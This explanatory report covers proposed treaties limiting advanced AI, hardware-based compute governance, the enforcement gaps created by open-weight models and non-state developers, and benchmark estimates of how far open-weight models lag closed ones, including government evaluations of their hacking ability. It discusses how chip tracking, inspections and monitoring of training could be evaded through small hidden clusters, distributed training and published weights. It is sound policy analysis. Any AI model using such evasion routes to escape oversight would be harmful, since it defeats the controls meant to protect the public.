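# Open-weight AI models and non-state developers as limits on treaties between states

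## What a treaty between states assumes about who controls AI

Since about 2023, researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They fear that future systems could help people make biological weapons, break into computer networks on a large scale, or escape human control. Like other treaties, such an agreement would bind only the states that signed it. It would constrain companies, research groups and individuals only as far as those states could find and stop them, so most proposals rely on controlling computing hardware. None is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places them at the conceptual or early negotiation stage and lists tools they depend on that are not yet reliable enough, such as usage meters built into chips.

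Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and some non-state developers complicate a treaty between states. How much depends on the resources needed to make a model and how few are needed to run it afterwards.

### Making a model and running it

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units act on one another. Training means adjusting those numbers over billions or trillions of examples. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. Answering one such request takes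 far less computing than training the model.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a model at the frontier (the highest capability any model has reached at a given date) may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run as a single copy. A company with a billion users still needs vast numbers of chips for inference, because it answers so many people at once.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, written FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation every second, they would need about two billion years to do that many.

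Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 data-center chip. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) price sixteen H100s at about $500,000, or about $31,000 each. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a single chip would take some 8,000 years to complete Grok 4's training. A hundred thousand would take a month, and longer in practice, since chips in a training run fall short of their rated speed. The unit is rough because it compares chips by their top speed on low-precision arithmetic, and Epoch AI cautions that their real usefulness varies with the task.

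With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers send in requests. Users can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can no longer withdraw, change or count those copies. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### The chain from a dangerous model to a government

The idea of limiting AI through its hardware comes from work on "compute governance" (compute means computing power) that took shape in 2023 and early 2024 and was modeled on nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) identified several difficulties that nuclear and AI treaties share, including the need to restrict both governments and companies. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compared AI chips to uranium centrifuges, which can make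 fuel for power stations or material for bombs depending on how their owners run them.

In Shavit's design, each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and its owner would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the records. The countries that produce chips would track them through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

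Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the general case for intervening on hardware. Large groups of chips are easy to detect, their owners can shut other people out, their power is measurable, and very few firms make them. Algorithms and data, by contrast, spread as copies. Put together, the reasoning in this literature forms a chain of five links:

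1. A dangerous capability requires a very large training run.
2. Such a run requires thousands of specialized chips.
3. The chips sit in large, visible data centers.
4. The data centers lie in the territory of states able to act.
5. The finished model stays with its operator.

If all five hold, a few governments can prevent a dangerous model by watching a limited number of buildings.

Past trends supported the claim about run size. Sastry and colleagues reported that the computing used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and that performance improved predictably as developers used more of it. New and possibly dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in the biggest runs. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which the next administration revoked, applied this logic by requiring companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.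 No publicly known model had exceeded that threshold in early 2024; Grok 4 later used about five times as much. But the order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which implies that some dangerous abilities may not need a huge run. Shavit also noted ongoing disagreement about whether large-scale training would remain important.

Specialized chips matter because a large run splits the work among thousands of processors that must constantly exchange results, and gaming cards have much slower connections. The supply chain for specialized chips is also very narrow. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center GPU design. With so few suppliers, counting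 chips as they leave the factory looks feasible, but finding those already sold is harder. Shavit conceded that hundreds of thousands were already in circulation, many without the security features the scheme needed, and that this untracked stock limited how small a run inspectors could reliably detect. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025.

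The largest AI data centers have become easier to detect. Epoch AI tracks 99 of them through satellite images and permits, and their combined power capacity exceeds New York City's peak demand. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and draws more than 1,200 megawatts, roughly as much as a city like San Diego. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But enforcing a treaty depends on finding the smallest site able to break the rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that as that size shrinks, the detection of hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail. Present methods can find a large data center, but it is unclear whether they would find a facility the size of a server rack. A training run may not even need a single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma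 and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that cut the traffic between chips, often by a factor of 500, so that distant machines can share the work. Observing a data center from outside also doesn't reveal what its chips are computing.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. A treaty between them could therefore cover about 90% of it. But about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If the same shares still held, about 1.6 million of them were outside both countries, which is close to the number OpenAI was using at the time. Barnett argues that enough untracked chips for one large run can undermine an agreement, however small a share of the total they are. A chip's location also doesn't fully determine who can use it, because customers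 can rent chips in other countries through the cloud.

The hardware argument does not extend to finished models. Shavit acknowledged that once someone has trained a model in violation of the rules, its weights can be passed on undetected and run on consumer graphics cards. Shavit put this problem outside the scope of the design, and added that policing citizens' personal computers would be ethically unacceptable. Sastry and colleagues concluded that governments must regulate development as well as use, because copies are so hard to find once they exist. A model stays with its operator only if the operator chooses to keep it and protects it from theft, and chip inspections help with neither. The comparison with uranium also fails here, because a state that hands over enriched uranium no longer has it, whereas a developer who publishes weights keeps the model and lets anyone else copy it.

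### State control and private ownership

Hardly any of this hardware belongs to governments. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that build the best-known models often rent their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and owned very little of that hardware. Scher and colleagues expect a private company to build the first superintelligence on the present course, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

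These treaties therefore assume that a government can give orders to whoever runs the machines, even if the state doesn't own them. It usually can when a large company runs them, because the company has premises, executives, bank accounts and an electricity contract to lose. For this reason, Shavit's scheme has two layers. Each government checks the companies on its own territory, and other governments or an international body check the result.

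Being private therefore does not by itself make a developer very hard to restrain. OpenAI is a non-state actor, but a government could restrain it far more easily than a scattered group of volunteers who own their computers and have no office. Restraint becomes difficult when officials cannot find the developers, or cannot withhold anything the developers need.

### Halting the frontier and denying a capability

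A treaty of this kind could have either of two aims. It could try to stop anyone from building a model more capable than the best one in existence, as Scher and colleagues propose. Or it could try to deny everyone some fixed capability, such as designing a pathogen or finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, even as AI in general keeps improving. Proposals do not always distinguish these aims, but the spread of AI affects them very differently.

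Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple way to see the difference. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on computing for training and *p* the performance of the resulting model. Then

*p* = *f*(*i*),

where *f* stands for the efficiency with which money turns into performance. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, *f* rises, with two results. For a fixed *p*, the necessary spending falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For a fixed *i*, performance goes up, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same progress let the biggest spenders build something better than a 93% classifier, and so they kept their lead.

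Every year, the access effect works against a treaty to deny a fixed capability. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 the largest data center could have repeated a training run of that size more than twenty times a month. Access spreads more abruptly when a developer releases the weights of a model that has the forbidden capability, because nobody else then needs to pay for training, only for the hardware for inference. Pilz and colleagues describe such a release as irreversible.

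A treaty to halt the frontier can survive many open-weight releases, because publishing a model weaker than the best existing one does not move the frontier. The treaty comes under pressure as other developers catch up with the halted leader. Limiting the size of training runs would not fully stop the leader either. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that better data and algorithms would continue to raise performance under a cap. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival powers and finds that it becomes harder to sustain over time, because growing computing power reduces the time a secret project needs to reach the frozen frontier. In one worked example, cooperation can be sustained for just under 19 months. That figure depends on the example's assumptions and is not a forecast, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

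A public model that can do AI research itself would undermine a treaty meant only to halt the frontier, as well as one meant to deny a capability. Barnett counts such models as catastrophically dangerous even if they could do no great harm directly, because they could drive rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone. Users of a public one could work on passing the frontier without first conducting a large training run. Barnett proposes stopping before anyone trains such a model, since afterwards inspectors would have to monitor even the small clusters able to run it.

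## How proposed treaties would bind companies, groups and individuals

An AI treaty would reach private developers in two steps, because a company that acts against a treaty's purpose normally commits no offense until the country where it operates has passed a law to enforce it. Governments would first promise one another to control certain conduct, and each would then legislate, license, inspect and prosecute at home. The biological and chemical weapons treaties work this way, and the AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues copies several procedures from the chemical weapons treaty.

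### Turning a state's promise into law

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 leaves it to member states to bind companies, groups and individuals. Article IV, a single sentence, requires each state to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production or possession of biological weapons in its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*). Each government chooses the measures, in line with its constitution. The convention has no inspectors, so other members have no routine means of checking whether the resulting laws work.

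The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more exact. Article VII requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids the state to do, and to back the ban with penal legislation that also covers its citizens abroad. The OPCW, which oversees the convention, accepts either criminal or administrative penalties. A model law written for new members repeats the convention's list of prohibited acts almost word for word but opens with "No person shall", so that the prohibitions apply to individuals. Members must also set up a National Authority as a point of contact and, as the OPCW explains, report the laws they adopt.

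In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 applies the treaty's ban to individuals. Federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction in 2014 because Congress had not clearly meant the act to cover an ordinary local assault. A treaty's effect on individuals therefore depends on how each country's lawmakers word the ban and how its courts interpret it.

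Local enforcement can also fail when the national government wants the rules enforced. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, until the central government sent its own inspectors. A provincial government that relies on an AI company for growth and prestige would have a similar reason to ignore the company's violations.

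### Resolution 1540 and its record

In February 2004 the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to supplying nuclear weapons technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had done little to stop his network, which used private firms in several countries and was centered in Pakistan, a state that had never joined the treaty.

Two months later, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* (2004), which applies to every UN member, whether or not it has signed any weapons treaty. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, the Council could make binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter because it had declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace and security.

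The resolution forbids states to support non-state actors who seek such weapons. It requires states to adopt and enforce laws against any non-state actor who makes, acquires, possesses, moves or uses one, and against anyone who helps with or pays for an attempt to do so. States must also account for and guard the materials involved, police their borders and license exports.

A non-state actor, for this purpose, is an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A company that handles dangerous pathogens under a government license would probably fall outside that definition. In debates about AI, the term usually also includes companies that operate legally.

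States have carried out the resolution unevenly. It called for a first report from each state within six months and set up a committee for at most two years. More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have now reported, some of them many years late, and the Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032. The committee's reviews in 2016 and 2022 found more laws in force but also lasting gaps, and controls on biological materials have generally lagged behind those on nuclear and chemical ones. The reviews rely heavily on what governments report about their own legislation, which is weak evidence of enforcement. Legislation can also take years. Malaysia had no general law on exports of sensitive goods until the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, although a Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network.

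The Council could in principle adopt a similar resolution on AI, which would bind even states that refused to sign a treaty. It would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. The existing resolution already covers technology on a national control list that someone could use to design one of these weapons, so a government that listed the weights of a suitably capable model could argue that the resolution extends to them. But accounting and physical protection do little to control files that anyone can copy.

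### When a state answers for private acts

International law does not usually treat a private group's conduct as the conduct of the state where it operates, unless the state directed the group or adopted the group's acts as its own. But the state is responsible for its own lack of due diligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable steps against a harm it knew or should have known about. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

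Due diligence requires a state to try to prevent harm. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice explained that a state with a duty to prevent harm must use all means reasonably available to it, and that a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. A state with more influence over the people likely to cause the harm has to do more.

A treaty on AI could therefore fail without any member violating it. Suppose volunteers train a prohibited model in a country that has passed a suitable law, watched chip sales and investigated tips. Its government could plausibly claim to have kept its promise, even though the model exists. If the government had known of the project and tolerated it, other states would have grounds for complaint even without an AI treaty, but they would still have to show that the project threatened their rights. That is harder to show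 when the project has only created a risk than when it has caused physical damage, such as damage to a ship.

### Training limits in the Scher draft

Under the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, each member "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction and does not permit any entity there to exceed set limits on training. Despite this firm wording, a court might follow the 2007 judgment and read "prevents" as a duty only to use all reasonable means. A Coalition Technical Body would administer the rules, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

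The limits apply to the number of operations in a training run. The last column below shows how long a run of each size would take on 16 H100-equivalents, the largest group of chips that the draft exempts from registration. The drafters calculated the times for 10²² and 10²⁴ operations using optimistic assumptions about efficiency, and the time for 10²³ follows from those two.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100-equivalents |
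|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition | Over 2 years |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibition | Over 73 days |

The ban would stop every company now at the frontier from training a successor in the usual way, since training Grok 4 took about 500 times the permitted number of operations. It would also have stopped DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training operations instead. They set the limit low partly because better algorithms will get more out of each operation.

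In the middle band, a developer would have to disclose its training code and data and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, at the facility, before it began. The Technical Body could then pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. These rules would apply equally to start-ups, universities and government laboratories, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. They would work only if the developer reported the run or someone else noticed it.

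Training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. The drafters chose that level so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and they regard models of that size as harmless so far. Fine-tuning counts as training, so the same allowance applies to anyone who modifies a downloaded model. Anyone could fine-tune a model on 16 of these chips for a week without approval, regardless of their purpose or how powerful the original model was.

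By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, many of them open-weight. Scher and colleagues concede that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". The separate cap of 10²³ operations is meant to prevent large modifications.

### Finding and tracking the chips

A limit on training is hard to enforce if inspectors cannot find the chips, so the draft requires each state to find every group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. The 25-gigabit threshold is above the speed of internet connections outside data centers, and the third test extends the rule to people who pool chips in different buildings.

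Each state would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval. Companies could keep their hardware, and large data centers could stay where they are. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a monitored building and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes with compensation.

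Registration would work best for businesses that intend to obey the law. A firm with 50 chips would declare them because concealment would put the whole business at risk, but a group determined to hide that many might succeed. The drafters estimate that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The registration limit is well below the size at which they are confident of detection. To find smaller sites, they rely on sales records, interviews with data-center technicians, police investigations and informants. States would have to protect whistleblowers, including employees, contractors and suppliers, from retaliation and offer them asylum. Contracts that forbid them to talk about violations would be void.

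Smaller groups of chips could stay in private hands without inspection. States would make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone was assembling a larger cluster. The drafters acknowledge that private citizens could build one from loose chips, but they decided against registering every chip because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once states have counted the clusters. That may be true of data-center hardware at the start, but it depends on good sales records and on owners not reselling chips secretly.

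Members could also request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The state concerned would have 24 hours to grant access, and inspectors could make at most 20 visits a year in any one country. Both the United States and China would have to consent to each visit, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant of the text on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training and cluster limits but lets a majority of a 15-member council order the visit. Twenty inspections might settle a dispute about a suspicious government facility but would do little against hundreds of small private clusters, which national police would have to find.

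New chips are easier to control because few companies make them. Monitors would track each chip from the factory to a declared facility, and production would have to stop wherever such tracking was impossible. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but the Technical Body would usually refuse sales to non-members. The rules would bind designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC through their governments. Taiwan, where TSMC has its headquarters, is a difficult case because of its disputed status. The drafters propose that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear facilities even though it does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

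### What the chips are doing

Declared facilities would be monitored continuously through resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the work operators report. If the Technical Body could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. These methods are mainly meant to distinguish training from inference. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could fit slow cables that let a cluster run a finished model but not train a new one.

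Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates on training rather than on how finished models are used. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't performing dangerous tasks. In August 2025 they thought the focus on training was acceptable, because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through inference. That judgment is now more than a year old. Like Barnett, they expect that a model able to cause a catastrophe through inference alone would force governments to control inference too.

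AI companies already monitor some inference, for example to detect customers who want help with biological weapons. This works only when customers send their requests to the company. A person who runs an open-weight model on eight H100s at home, without training anything, would break none of the draft's numerical limits and would not face inspection.

### States and groups outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up within perhaps a couple of years. The draft treaty therefore pressures states that stay out. Members would deny them AI chips and chipmaking machines, but let them rent monitored chips in member countries. Members could then impose sanctions,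 asset restrictions and visa bans. Members themselves could keep and operate large clusters under supervision, which gives states a reason to join.

Export controls would not stop an outsider that already had enough hardware. Finke considers a country outside an agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and Finke recommends the same notice period for members that withdraw, so that the other members could respond in time. Finke also expects companies inside the agreement to work hard to meet any conditions for relaxing the limits, whether or not this serves the conditions' purpose. A private developer can therefore weaken an agreement lawfully by influencing when it ends.

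As a last resort, the Scher draft lets members sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The target can be "a State or other actor", so members could act against a private group without waiting for its government. The draft justifies such action as self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to armed attack, and many governments would probably deny that even a very dangerous training run qualifies. Force would also not work against a model already on thousands of private computers, because there is no single target to strike as there is with a large data center.

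Individuals would face penalties at home as well, since each state would have to punish researchers who pursue banned lines of work.

### A treaty that lets development continue

Other proposals would regulate advanced models without stopping them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals, which would start regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range. Some would allow only an international laboratory to conduct training runs above a second threshold. The paper's own Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves the threshold to government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models in countries such as Britain and Japan, and allows no exemption for an international laboratory.

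A developer above the threshold could continue as long as it convinced the institutes that its model posed no unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, with access to its internal workings. If the institutes were not convinced, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors would check how well the company protected its systems from intruders and managed risk.

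The proposal would also make cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much computing each one uses. That would expose a developer who rented enough chips for a large training run. A developer who used privately owned chips would not appear in those records, although the proposal also provides for tracking chip sales and inspecting sites. The proposal sets no registration threshold comparable to the 16 H100-equivalents in the Scher draft.

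The main weakness of this treaty is its reliance on tests. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's own position that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A mistaken approval would matter most for an open-weight model, because an order to pause would come too late once the weights were published. None of the recommended provisions expressly restricts the publication of weights, although an institute could presumably count a planned release among the risks of misuse. Frontier development would also continue under this treaty, so auditors would have to judge steadily more capable models. The Scher draft avoids that problem but makes a much greater sacrifice, giving up most further progress in general-purpose AI.

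The commitments governments and companies have actually made are far weaker than either proposal. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. By the same account, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Because the companies signed in their own names, their commitments can take effect before national laws are passed, but developers that did not sign have made no such commitments.

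## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In 2026, most measurements put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed ones. The lag indicates how long a capability stays with companies that can monitor or withdraw it, and so how much time states might have to act under a treaty. Estimates differ because analysts test different skills and calculate the lag in different ways.

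### How analysts count the months

Analysts usually measure the lag with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks that many models attempt, or with an index that combines several benchmarks. They take the score of the best open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this method on December 3, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Measuring the lag on release day therefore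 makes open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are on average over the days between releases.

The lag is different from the gap in capability on a given date. On December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind. If *C*(*t*) is the best closed score at time *t* and *O*(*t*) the best open-weight score, then

gap(*t*) = *C*(*t*) − *O*(*t*)

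lag(*t*) = *t* − *s*, where *s* is the earliest time at which *C*(*s*) ≥ *O*(*t*).

When closed models improve at a steady rate, the capability gap between them and open-weight models is roughly that rate multiplied by the time lag. If closed models began to improve twice as fast and open-weight models stayed three months behind, the gap would double. The lag better indicates how long a capability is available only in closed models, but the gap matters more to a defender who has the best closed model and wants to know how much weaker an attacker's open-weight model is today.

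Published estimates of the lag all give the age of closed models that open-weight models have already matched. Nobody can yet measure how long today's best closed model will stay ahead of open-weight ones.

### General ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

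The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of a match. For each day in the period, the analysts took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent leading closed model that was not significantly better. They re-estimated every score many times from randomly resampled benchmark results, and counted two models as matched if the open-weight one scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If they had required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag would have been six months.

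Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, illustrates the difference. It scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By the stricter rule, it was at least five months behind when it came out. But the uncertainty range around its score, 148 to 159, is wider than the average gap, so a small difference between two models may be noise. Neither rule is clearly wrong, and the choice between them changes the estimated lag by two months.

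The rise from 7 to 8 points means little because points are not comparable between the two editions of Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5 in the data published in October 2025, but the two models are less than 3 points apart in the May 2026 data, apparently because the whole scale shifts as new results come in.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has found longer lags. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April, about eight months behind the frontier and level with GPT-5. CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

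*p* = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts the difference into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

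DeepSeek's own figures suggest a lag of only about two months. CAISI attributes the difference from its own estimate to the choice of benchmarks. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of them are not public. The table compares DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, a closed model that OpenAI released in the same month.

| Benchmark | Public | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
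| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32% (estimate) | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Partly | 46% | 79% |

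One explanation is that developers train on public benchmarks, or on tasks much like them, so the models' scores exaggerate what they can do elsewhere. That would fit the large differences on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but the hacking challenges are public and show an equally large difference. A test's difficulty must also affect the size of the difference, because two models that both score above 95% on a mathematics test are less than five points apart, even if one is much stronger.

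Similar discrepancies appeared with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai said the model's coding ability fell between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI rated it as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

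A 2026 forum analysis of 17 benchmarks separated public from private tests more systematically. For each benchmark, it used a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. The recent lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

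The analysis has weaknesses that could make the private figure too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose setup errors can lower the scores. Closed developers have also had some access to supposedly private tests, including one that OpenAI could see. Few benchmarks have been run on every important model, so the analysis depends on judgments about which comparisons to accept, and an AI model made the initial decisions. The hosting problem does not explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers and reproduced some of the developers' published scores as a check.

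The difference between public and private test results probably reflects a real weakness in open-weight models, although the size of that weakness is uncertain. The lag may be even longer on practical work, because developers also train for the kinds of tasks that private benchmarks contain. Those tasks are easy to grade automatically, unlike much practical work.

Results on unusual tasks are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes a September 2026 test of how well models reason about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months, while scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

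CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones, rather than closed models with open-weight ones. The leading Chinese models it tested this year are open-weight, but an American open-weight model can be much further behind. Raschka found that Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December, was 175 days behind at its release, almost three times the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

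### Hacking

General scores are weak evidence about any particular danger. Among dangerous skills, hacking is the one for which the lag has been measured most. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and two kinds of test.

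The narrow tests were 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at a task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

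The longer tests took place on simulated networks. In one, called The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. On average, GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

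AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months combines these two results for GLM-5.2. In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls outside the new range on the simulated network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not the strongest of its time. AISI gives less weight to the network tests because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks.

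The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |
| Network attempt using 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
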